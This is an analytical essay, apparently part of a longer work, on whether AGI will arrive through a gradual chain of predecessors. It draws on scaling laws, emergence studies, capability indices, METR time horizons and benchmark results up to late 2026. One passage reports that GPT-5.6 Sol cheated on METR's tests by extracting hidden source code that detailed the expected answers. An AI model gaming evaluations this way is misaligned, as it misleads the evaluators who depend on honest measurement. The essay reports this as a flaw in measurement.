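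AI has also gained abilities in a different order from our ancestors. Apes could climb, use tools and find their way through a forest millions of years before any of their relatives could talk, whereas AI systems could write essays before they could reliably tidy a room. A forecaster who expected AI to pass through a chimpanzee stage on the way to language would not have predicted the systems that were built. Human evolution is therefore a poor guide to which abilities AGI's last predecessors will lack.

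Ngo saw three ways engineers might still repeat evolution's mistakes. They can overlook simple ideas for years, as he thinks the field did with neural networks after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. They understand little of what goes on inside a trained network, so a missing ingredient may be hard to notice. They may also be unable to train directly for general ability, and instead train on tasks that are easy to score and hope that it follows, as evolution selected for survival and produced minds that can do physics.

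He added that the effect of growing compute depends on how it combines with ideas. If the two substitute for each other, steady growth in compute will smooth out progress even if ideas arrive irregularly. If ideas multiply the value of compute, as the transformer did, a late discovery will cause a bigger jump than an early one. Ngo guessed in 2020 that AI was moving from the first situation to the second.

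Human evolution establishes that a general mind is physically possible and can run on about 20 watts. It probably also shows that fairly small changes to a brain can have enormous effects in the right surroundings. It can't show how often general intelligence evolves, because a species has to become intelligent before it can study its own history, and nobody has other planets to compare. It also can't show how large the steps between engineered systems will be, because evolution had to make each generation a slight modification of its parents, while a company can train its next model at whatever size it can afford.

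## Experiments on scaling

The species between apes and humans survive only as fossils, so their minds can't be tested, but AI researchers can train the same kind of model at many sizes and test each one. If general ability rises in small steps as size increases, then slightly less general predecessors to AGI are at least possible with that method, and anyone with enough money can build them.

### From size to error

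Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure a model's error by its loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if it is always 50%, the loss is 0.69. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

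*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find *E* and the other constants by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so if developers increase *N* and *D* together, they can write the law in terms of compute, *C*:

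*L* = *E* + λ / *C*^η

If η were 0.15, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 29% of the loss above *E*. The curve has no jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves had held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested how far the formula extrapolates. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a few of the small models to predict the loss of a model trained with 300 times their combined compute, and the prediction was off by 0.7%.

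A forecaster who knows that the loss will fall from 2.0 to 1.9 still doesn't know what the new model will be able to do. The link between loss and ability matters more than the loss itself for the claim that a chain of slightly less general systems will precede AGI.

### Broad scores

Gadre and colleagues found that the average error over 17 tests, which included common sense, reading and simple algorithms, followed another smooth curve as the loss fell. By combining the two curves, they predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter model using a twentieth of its compute. They repeated this with three sets of training data. Their predictions for single tests were much less accurate.

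| What they predicted | Smallest error of the three | Largest error of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 17 tests | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 1.9% | 17% |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 5% | 29% |
| LAMBADA, the last word of a passage | 14% | 17% |
| HellaSwag, how a situation continues | 26% | 82% |

Averaging presumably helps because surprises on different tests partly cancel out. The quantization model, in which a network learns many separate skills, each abruptly, would produce the same pattern.

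The choice of tests also helped the forecast. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tests and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by ten percentage points. This excluded any ability completely absent in small models, although they report that adding tests with scores near chance did not invalidate their results. The forecast also needed data from a fairly large model. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the smallest of the three errors for the average rose from 0.05% to more than 10%.

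Forecasts are less accurate when they extrapolate further. In a 2024 study that Shah and colleagues summarize, David Owen extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks through a tenfold increase in compute, with errors as large as 20 percentage points. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), his most accurate forecasts used a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which scores stay low, climb, and then level off near the maximum. Shah and colleagues call scores on these benchmarks fairly predictable. That rules out a leap from no ability to full ability, but 20 points could easily separate a system that is useless for a job from one that can do it.

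Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models by using 77 that other people had already released, from 21 families. They collected each model's scores on eight benchmarks and looked for a few underlying numbers that would reproduce most of the differences. One number, roughly a weighted average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main number *S* rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

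*S* ≈ θ × log *C* + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. Shah and colleagues note that the main number rises smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute and conclude that something like general competence does too.

This is probably the best experimental evidence for gradual predecessors within one method. But this number, like the general factor in mice, summarizes only the tests the researchers chose. Those tests were short and had known answers, and none required a model to learn a new field over several months.

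Ruan and colleagues also used a curve fitted only to weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, which has to take many actions in a row. The prediction required GPT-4's scores on simpler benchmarks, so nobody could have made it before OpenAI trained the model. But the result shows that GPT-4 was not much better as an agent than its other abilities would suggest. If models had to pass a hidden threshold before good benchmark scores led to good performance as agents, the prediction should have failed.

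### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Wei and colleagues collected cases in which abilities seemed to appear suddenly rather than gradually as models grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph, performance stays near chance as models grow, then rises sharply. Their examples involved models from 2020 to 2022.

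| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Questions from 57 academic and professional subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 5 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

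The last case misled GPT-3's own developers. Their largest model did no better than chance, and they suggested that a different kind of network might do better. Google's PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and about eight times as much compute.

These abilities arrived at different scales, even if each one arrived abruptly. The first and last thresholds in the table differ by a factor of about 28,000, and the models in between had some of the abilities and lacked others, which looks like a chain. The MMLU result, which Wei and colleagues found striking, is more of a problem for gradualists, because a rise across 57 subjects at once is a rise in breadth. But later work suggests a more mundane explanation, that the sharp rise came when models learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format.

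Shah and colleagues searched this literature for the jumps that would worry them most, from chance to above 90% accuracy, and found only a few. GPT-3 made one on MAWPS, a set of math word problems, and GPT-4 made another on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Researchers had picked Hindsight Neglect because larger models tended to do worse on it. Most other reported jumps were smaller than 50 percentage points.

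In both cases, the model had about ten or more times the training compute of the one before it. Ruan and colleagues argue that a few widely spaced models can make any steep curve look like a sudden jump. They re-examined four of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list with many more models and found smooth S-shaped curves. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where the curve would steepen. Their formulas, published in May 2024, continued to predict performance well for models that came out later, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

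Developers sometimes train a model with ten times the compute of their last one. At the fourfold yearly growth that Shah and colleagues cite, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If nobody builds the models in between, the public will see a sudden jump in capability, even if capability rises smoothly with compute.

### The choice of measure

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two measures that give no credit for getting closer to the right answer. One gives a mark only if the whole answer exactly matches the correct one, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

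Suppose an answer has *n* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If mistakes are independent, then

P(whole answer right) = *p*^*n*

A small improvement in *p* can therefore produce a large improvement in the score when *n* is large. The same arithmetic applies to a job with many steps if one uncorrected mistake ruins it.

| Reliability per step | Success on a task of 5 steps | Success on a task of 500 steps |
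|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 97.5% | 8% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 95% |

Raising a system's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes its results on short tasks, but on long tasks it takes the system from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, the sudden improvement became steady. When they kept the strict measure but used many more test questions, even the small models got a few answers right. They also made "emergent" abilities appear in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a harsh enough measure.

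Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occurred in multiple-choice tests, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

Another reply is that the strict measure is often the one that matters. An employer wants to know whether a program works, not how many of its characters are correct. Shah and colleagues accept much of the critique but raise this point against their own side. They add that researchers who find a smooth measure only after seeing a jump may be benefiting from hindsight, and that tasks such as writing code that passes its tests have no obvious smooth substitute.

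According to the critique, many apparent jumps in ability are threshold effects. Someone trying to anticipate AGI can still measure reliability per step long before a system succeeds at the whole task. How quickly reliability improves also matters. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the rate of mistakes. Starting from 99% reliability per step, successive models would succeed at the 500-step task 0.7%, 8%, 29% and 54% of the time. In that case there would be weak predecessors, and people would probably notice them.

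The calculation assumes that a system never catches its own mistakes. If a system that is 99% reliable learned to notice and undo nine out of ten of its mistakes, it would in effect become 99.9% reliable. One new skill could then account for the whole rise from 0.7% to 61%, without any intermediate version.

### Limits of the critique

Smooth measures have also helped forecasters less than the critique suggested. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on multiple-choice tests. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer usually rose predictably with compute. On one science test, its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. But a multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, and once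 the researchers took those into account, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong.

For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 2% and a tempting wrong answer 1%. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, yet the larger model gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score, a smooth measure based on the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth, did not restore predictability.

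*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found something closer to a real threshold. Models did not improve on MMLU or a Chinese equivalent until their loss fell below a certain level. The same pattern appeared in accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer, so it wasn't simply the result of using an all-or-nothing metric.

### Luck and timing

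Since then, researchers have found that one model can learn an ability while another of the same design and size does not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained hundreds of copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, some copies did well, others failed, and few fell in between.

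As the models got larger, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. But the share of copies that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones. Zhao and colleagues still found separate groups of successful and failed copies when they used a smooth measure of error, so they conclude that the jumps are real for individual models, while the probability of a jump changes smoothly with size. No copy succeeded below a certain size, but that size was well below the one at which most copies succeeded.

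Researchers found the same pattern in language models with half a billion parameters. They erased the last part of the network, retrained it from 80 random starting points, and tested each resulting copy on MMLU. With a suitable mix of training data, some copies learned to give valid multiple-choice answers, while others scored close to zero. All the copies of a model three times as large learned to give valid answers.

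This makes a single series of models harder to interpret. Suppose the chance of learning some ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size has about a 9% chance of seeing no sign of it in the first four. The fifth model would then look like a leap, though another developer's much smaller model might have learned the ability. Companies can't afford to check this by training their largest model 80 times.

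Luck matters less for AGI if AGI needs many separate abilities. If it needs 20, and a model has a 90% chance of learning each, a typical model will have 18 and about one in eight will have all 20. Most developers would then see several models fall just short before one has them all. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, since the one missing ability may matter enormously.

Abilities can also appear abruptly within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose makers saved copies throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers by repeating what had come earlier. The probability it gave to the right number stayed close to zero for thousands of training steps, then shot up between one saved copy and the next. Larger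 models made this jump earlier on average. Some of the smallest models never made it, but all ten versions at each of the two largest sizes did.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. When they put the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the leap into the copy saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. It already had nearly everything else it needed, so someone who tested only whether it could do the task would have badly underestimated how close it was.

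*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, says a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds under different measures, test questions and prompts, and if there is evidence of a mechanism. The Pythia result does well by this standard, since the researchers used a continuous measure and found a mechanism. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including the length of the words the models produced and the range of their vocabulary.

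The 2023 critique was right that harsh scoring produced many of the published jumps in ability, but newer experiments show that networks do sometimes learn things suddenly. Most of these sudden changes are narrow. The largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues tested has 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth as many as GPT-3, and no one has shown a similarly abrupt change in general ability. That would require a network to suddenly learn something that many other abilities depend on. Ruthenis suggested that general intelligence might form within a few steps of a training run. These experiments make that speed more believable, but they don't show that there is any such underlying ability to learn.

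### Davidson's estimate

Davidson's 2023 forecast measures the chain by the share of cognitive work AI could do, rather than by test scores. He estimated that going from AI that could do 20% of this work to AI that could do practically all of it would take a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute and a median of three years. He put the chance that it would take less than one year at about 25%, and more than ten years at about 20%. He counted only work that AI could do readily, without years of reorganizing businesses around the technology.

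Davidson based the figure of 10,000 on his reading of conflicting evidence, not on an experiment, and he thought anything from tenfold to a billionfold was possible. The difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains suggested a gap of only about tenfold. But language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less compute than others, and real jobs probably vary more than benchmarks do. In that case, AI could use its speed and memory to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work long before it could do the rest.

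The number of years depends heavily on this gap. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows about elevenfold a year.

| Size of the gap in effective compute | Time to cross it at that rate |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 11 months |
| 10,000-fold | 3.8 years |
| Billionfold | 8.5 years |

Davidson expected AI's help with research to make the crossing about two and a half times as fast. He also thought growth might slow as developers ran out of spare chips to buy.

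Davidson's model had investors starting to take AI seriously in about 2034 and AGI arriving in the early 2040s, but the money came much sooner. Shah and colleagues noted in 2025 that NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI chips, had grown about thirtyfold in five years. In Davidson's model, an earlier AGI also means a shorter transition. When he assumed that AGI would take about 100,000 times less compute than his median estimate, the chance of crossing the gap within three years rose from 50% to 70%.

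Davidson's case for a wide gap has held up better. As he expected, current systems are extremely uneven. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for long-term memory. But there is no agreed way to measure what share of cognitive work an AI could readily do, so it is hard to know whether the three years have already begun. Sales are a poor guide because he was estimating what AI could do, not what companies would use it for.

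Davidson's model assumes that ability rises continuously with effective compute, so the estimate also can't show whether AGI will have gradual predecessors, only how long the chain would be if it does.

### One method at a time

In scaling experiments, researchers vary the size of a model and keep its design fixed. This makes the results easier to interpret, but researchers can infer little about the next method from a scaling law for the last. Someone in 2016 with a perfect scaling law for LSTMs could not have used it to work out how transformers would improve.

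A new way of using models can improve large ones without helping small ones, which makes its benefit hard to predict from small experiments. In chain-of-thought prompting, users ask a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that with LaMDA this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. A researcher who had tried it on small models would have had good reason to give up on it. Once people knew about the technique, they could get better answers from existing large models.

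Shah and colleagues warn that most academic studies of emergence leave out improvements like this, and that including them might reveal larger jumps. If someone outside a company finds a much better way to use a model the company already sells, all of the model's users could gain new abilities before anyone has tested those abilities for safety.

Scaling experiments can help predict how much a technique will improve stronger models, but only once the technique has been invented. Ruan and colleagues, for example, used weak models to predict fairly accurately how much the existing technique of chain-of-thought prompting would improve stronger ones at mathematics.

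Changing a model's design can also move the thresholds. Baherwani and colleagues tried MLP-Mixer, a network that combines information from different positions without attention, on an artificial task that transformers learned in abrupt steps. It was about ten times better than a transformer at learning the pattern the task required. This was only one task, and MLP-Mixer may have no such advantage on ordinary text. Still, an ability that seems to require a very large model may require one only because of how transformers learn. If Byrnes is right that a more brain-like method exists, even a complete set of scaling laws for transformers would not show how large a brain-like system must be to become generally intelligent.

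## Successive AI systems up to 2026

Outside scaling experiments, companies can change a model's size, design, data, training method and tools at once. The systems they have released since 2023 are therefore more direct evidence about whether AI advances in small steps when developers use whatever methods work.

### One scale for many tests

No single test can track this progress for long, because early models score almost nothing on it and later ones almost 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data about AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats a model's expected score on each benchmark as an S-shaped curve:

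score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's general capability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so Epoch AI can estimate all these numbers together. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

A smooth rise in θ can still take models from failure to success on one test. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3, a model at 140 should score 5%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 95%.

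Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024. Epoch AI lists thirteen models that broke it in turn over the next two years.

| Model | Released | Index | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
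| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The average gain is 2.5 points, or about two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Most gains are smaller than the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 159 to 166 for Fable 5 and 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro. So it is often unclear whether a model was better than the last record-holder, but a 15-point gain would be clear.

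The steps also look small when measured in effective compute. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that growth accounts for the index's rise, each new record reflected, on average, about 1.5 times the effective compute of the previous one. Crossing Davidson's estimated 10,000-fold gap would then take a long chain of about 22 such steps over four years.

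OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score was close to Epoch AI's trend line, which was fitted to models released up to June and had reached 165.3 by September.

An index of AI capabilities can rise for years while one necessary ability stays at zero, as long-term memory did on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scorecard, even though GPT-5 scored 30 percentage points more than GPT-4 overall. Two scores aren't enough to determine the size of the steps between those models, but Epoch AI's data include nine record-holders between them. If the ten steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5 were equal on the scorecard, each added about three percentage points.

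In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as Fable 5.1 and six more than GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points by November. The 12-point increase may not all reflect a better model, because Artificial Analysis revises the tests in its index. Fable 5.2 also averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as much text as the median competitor, so some of its lead may come from using more computation on each answer.

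Results also depend on the scoring rule. Version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index includes a test of 657 office tasks. Astra scored 68.5% with credit for partly finished work, but it met every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of the tasks. A company that wanted to hand over whole tasks would care more about the second figure.

### The break in 2024

The two largest gains in the table are the first two. Between June and December 2024, the record rose by 12.7 points, which would have taken more than two years at the earlier rate of six points a year. AI Impacts' formula subtracts the six months that passed, giving a jump of about 1.6 years, spread over two reasoning models.

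Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting them to earlier data and checking their predictions against later data. On three of four measures, the best fit was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models. The switch to reasoning models brought a one-off jump, then progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no such change. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

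In Epoch AI's later data, the older and newer trend lines were 4.7 points apart in September 2024, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A year later, the newer line was about 12 points above where the older one would have been. As with the transformer, the change in speed therefore mattered more than the initial jump.

Even the jump depends partly on the choice of curve. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet, which rules out a jump. It put the change of speed in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. If there was a jump in September, a curve without one would have to bend earlier to fit the data.

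Non-reasoning models also kept improving. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI counts as one, came out in February 2025 and scored 137.6, well above GPT-4 but five points below o1. Someone who had followed only non-reasoning models would have been surprised by the new record, but it would have exceeded their expectations by months of progress rather than decades.

GPT-4 was less of a leap than it may have seemed. Epoch AI's extended data put GPT-3.5 at 118.6 in March 2022 and GPT-4 at 125.8 a year later, when the record was rising by about eight points a year. The margins of error are wide for models this old. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 kept its lead far longer than any other model. Claude 3 Opus passed it almost a year later, by a fraction of a point.

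Google DeepMind has similar internal evidence. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI's help with research. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organizational investment. Outsiders can't check the index, and the company's explanation for its progress may already have changed. The News International reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, in an interview published in late November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

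### How long a task AI can finish

Test scores can be hard to relate to useful work, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task they can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the time a human expert takes, not the time the AI takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each AI agent six times on every task. It fits a curve that can be written as

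P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time, *k* is the steepness, and *h* is the time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, doubling an agent's horizon raises its success rate on tasks of the old length from 50% to 67%.

Performance on individual tasks is less gradual than this curve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

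OpenAI's successive reasoning models had horizons of 22 minutes (o1-preview, September 2024), 39 minutes (o1, December 2024), 91 minutes (o3, April 2025) and 137 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025). The horizon therefore grew by factors of 1.8, 2.3 and 1.5. These steps are small compared with the total growth since 2019, when GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues at METR published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a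 year.

A 40-hour week is about four doublings from GPT-5's horizon, and Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5. That pace is close to the trend and doesn't imply a sudden leap, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. An earlier change of tasks made little difference. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models that January, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

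Cheating is a more serious problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate of Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it treated those runs. This makes it hard to say how much the horizon increased in the next step, from Sol to Astra.

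### Tests that went from failure to success

Some individual tests show much larger leaps. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 5%. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation.

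Other systems had achieved intermediate results before o3 scored 76%. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 18% in September, and people had got much higher scores out of older models, according to Chollet and colleagues' technical report on the 2024 ARC Prize. Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, and Jeremy Berman reached 54% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o3's score was still a large improvement on the 54% achieved by the best earlier complete systems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different. It scored only 53% at its medium setting, and it beat the previous record on Epoch AI's index by 2.4 points.

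The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that Astra got the lower score with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software and the higher one with an adapter for OpenAI's model. According to the software vendor MindStudio, an earlier OpenAI model's score rose from 7.8% to about 38% only because testers let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. Under roughly comparable conditions, then, scores rose from 8% to 63%, or from 38% to nearly 100%, between the earlier model and Astra.

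Either is a big step. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra "a meaningful step change", citing how efficiently it learned to solve new environments. According to MindStudio, the foundation has also cautioned that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. Still, Bensinger's idea of AGI requires a system to cope with fields that are new to it. If ARC-AGI-3 measures this ability better than most benchmarks do, Epoch AI's index understates how much more general Astra was than its predecessors.

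Astra was further ahead of schedule at reasoning without writing out any steps. In April 2026, a group of researchers gave a median forecast that models would do seven-minute tasks this way by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers estimate that Astra can already do tasks of about 15 to 40 minutes, roughly three years ahead of their forecast. The estimate is uncertain because Astra could do nearly all the tasks in their test. Developers have mostly tried to improve models that do write out their steps, so this may be another example of AI Impacts' finding that jumps are more common in features that aren't a product's main purpose.

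The leap in hacking is the hardest to reconcile with a gradual chain. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. OpenAI released Sol only eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra. The network was hardened, but the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

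Success on the whole network is all-or-nothing, while easier tests show more gradual progress. The institute (AISI) also has a smaller, weakly defended network that takes 32 steps to break into. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in six of ten.

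GPT-5.6 Sol also had partial success on other hacking tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well the two models find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

So Astra did have a weaker predecessor, and someone following all these tests could have expected models to break into hardened networks before long. The AI Security Institute had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models were already ahead of that trend. But someone defending a network like the hardest one would have gone from safe to exposed in a single release. A model that could break in one time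 in ten would have given that person a much better warning than knowing that Sol could find 17% of the hard flaws.

Mathematics scores follow the same pattern over a longer period. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports results on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-style problems with known answers. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored below 10%, GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, and Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026. Li Shuiqing (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, reports 97.6% for Astra.

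Success on open problems came later and looked more sudden. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. At the old average pace, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, so AI Impacts' formula would give a jump of over 33 years.

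That calculation counts six months of work as one event. Each solution alone was worth roughly a year of earlier progress, and the results came from different systems. Genewein and colleagues describe OpenAI producing hundreds of manuscripts in a single batch, so the timing of publication also makes the progress look more sudden than it was. An open problem stays on the list until someone solves it completely, so near misses don't count. The benchmark scores suggest that the underlying ability rose over about a year, but most of the effect on mathematics came in the second half of that year. This is largely what Yudkowsky meant when he said people could find a predecessor in hindsight that hadn't mattered.

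### More general in which direction?

The claim that AGI will be preceded by slightly less general systems assumes that people can rank systems by generality, which is difficult with current systems. Lee breaks Epoch AI's index down by subject. In September 2026, Astra led overall and in mathematics, where it scored a record 170 points, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

A chain in which each system is at least as good as the last at everything is too strict a requirement. If each new model had an independent 90% chance of improving in each of ten domains, it would improve in all ten only about a third of the time. The claim makes more sense if it is about the industry's best systems taken together, or about average performance across domains.

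METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizons for two kinds of work are a thousandfold apart and both double every 3.6 months, the slower one will reach any given level three years after the faster one. This unevenness lengthens the chain, because AI would take over one kind of work after another, and the systems just before AGI would already be able to do most of them.

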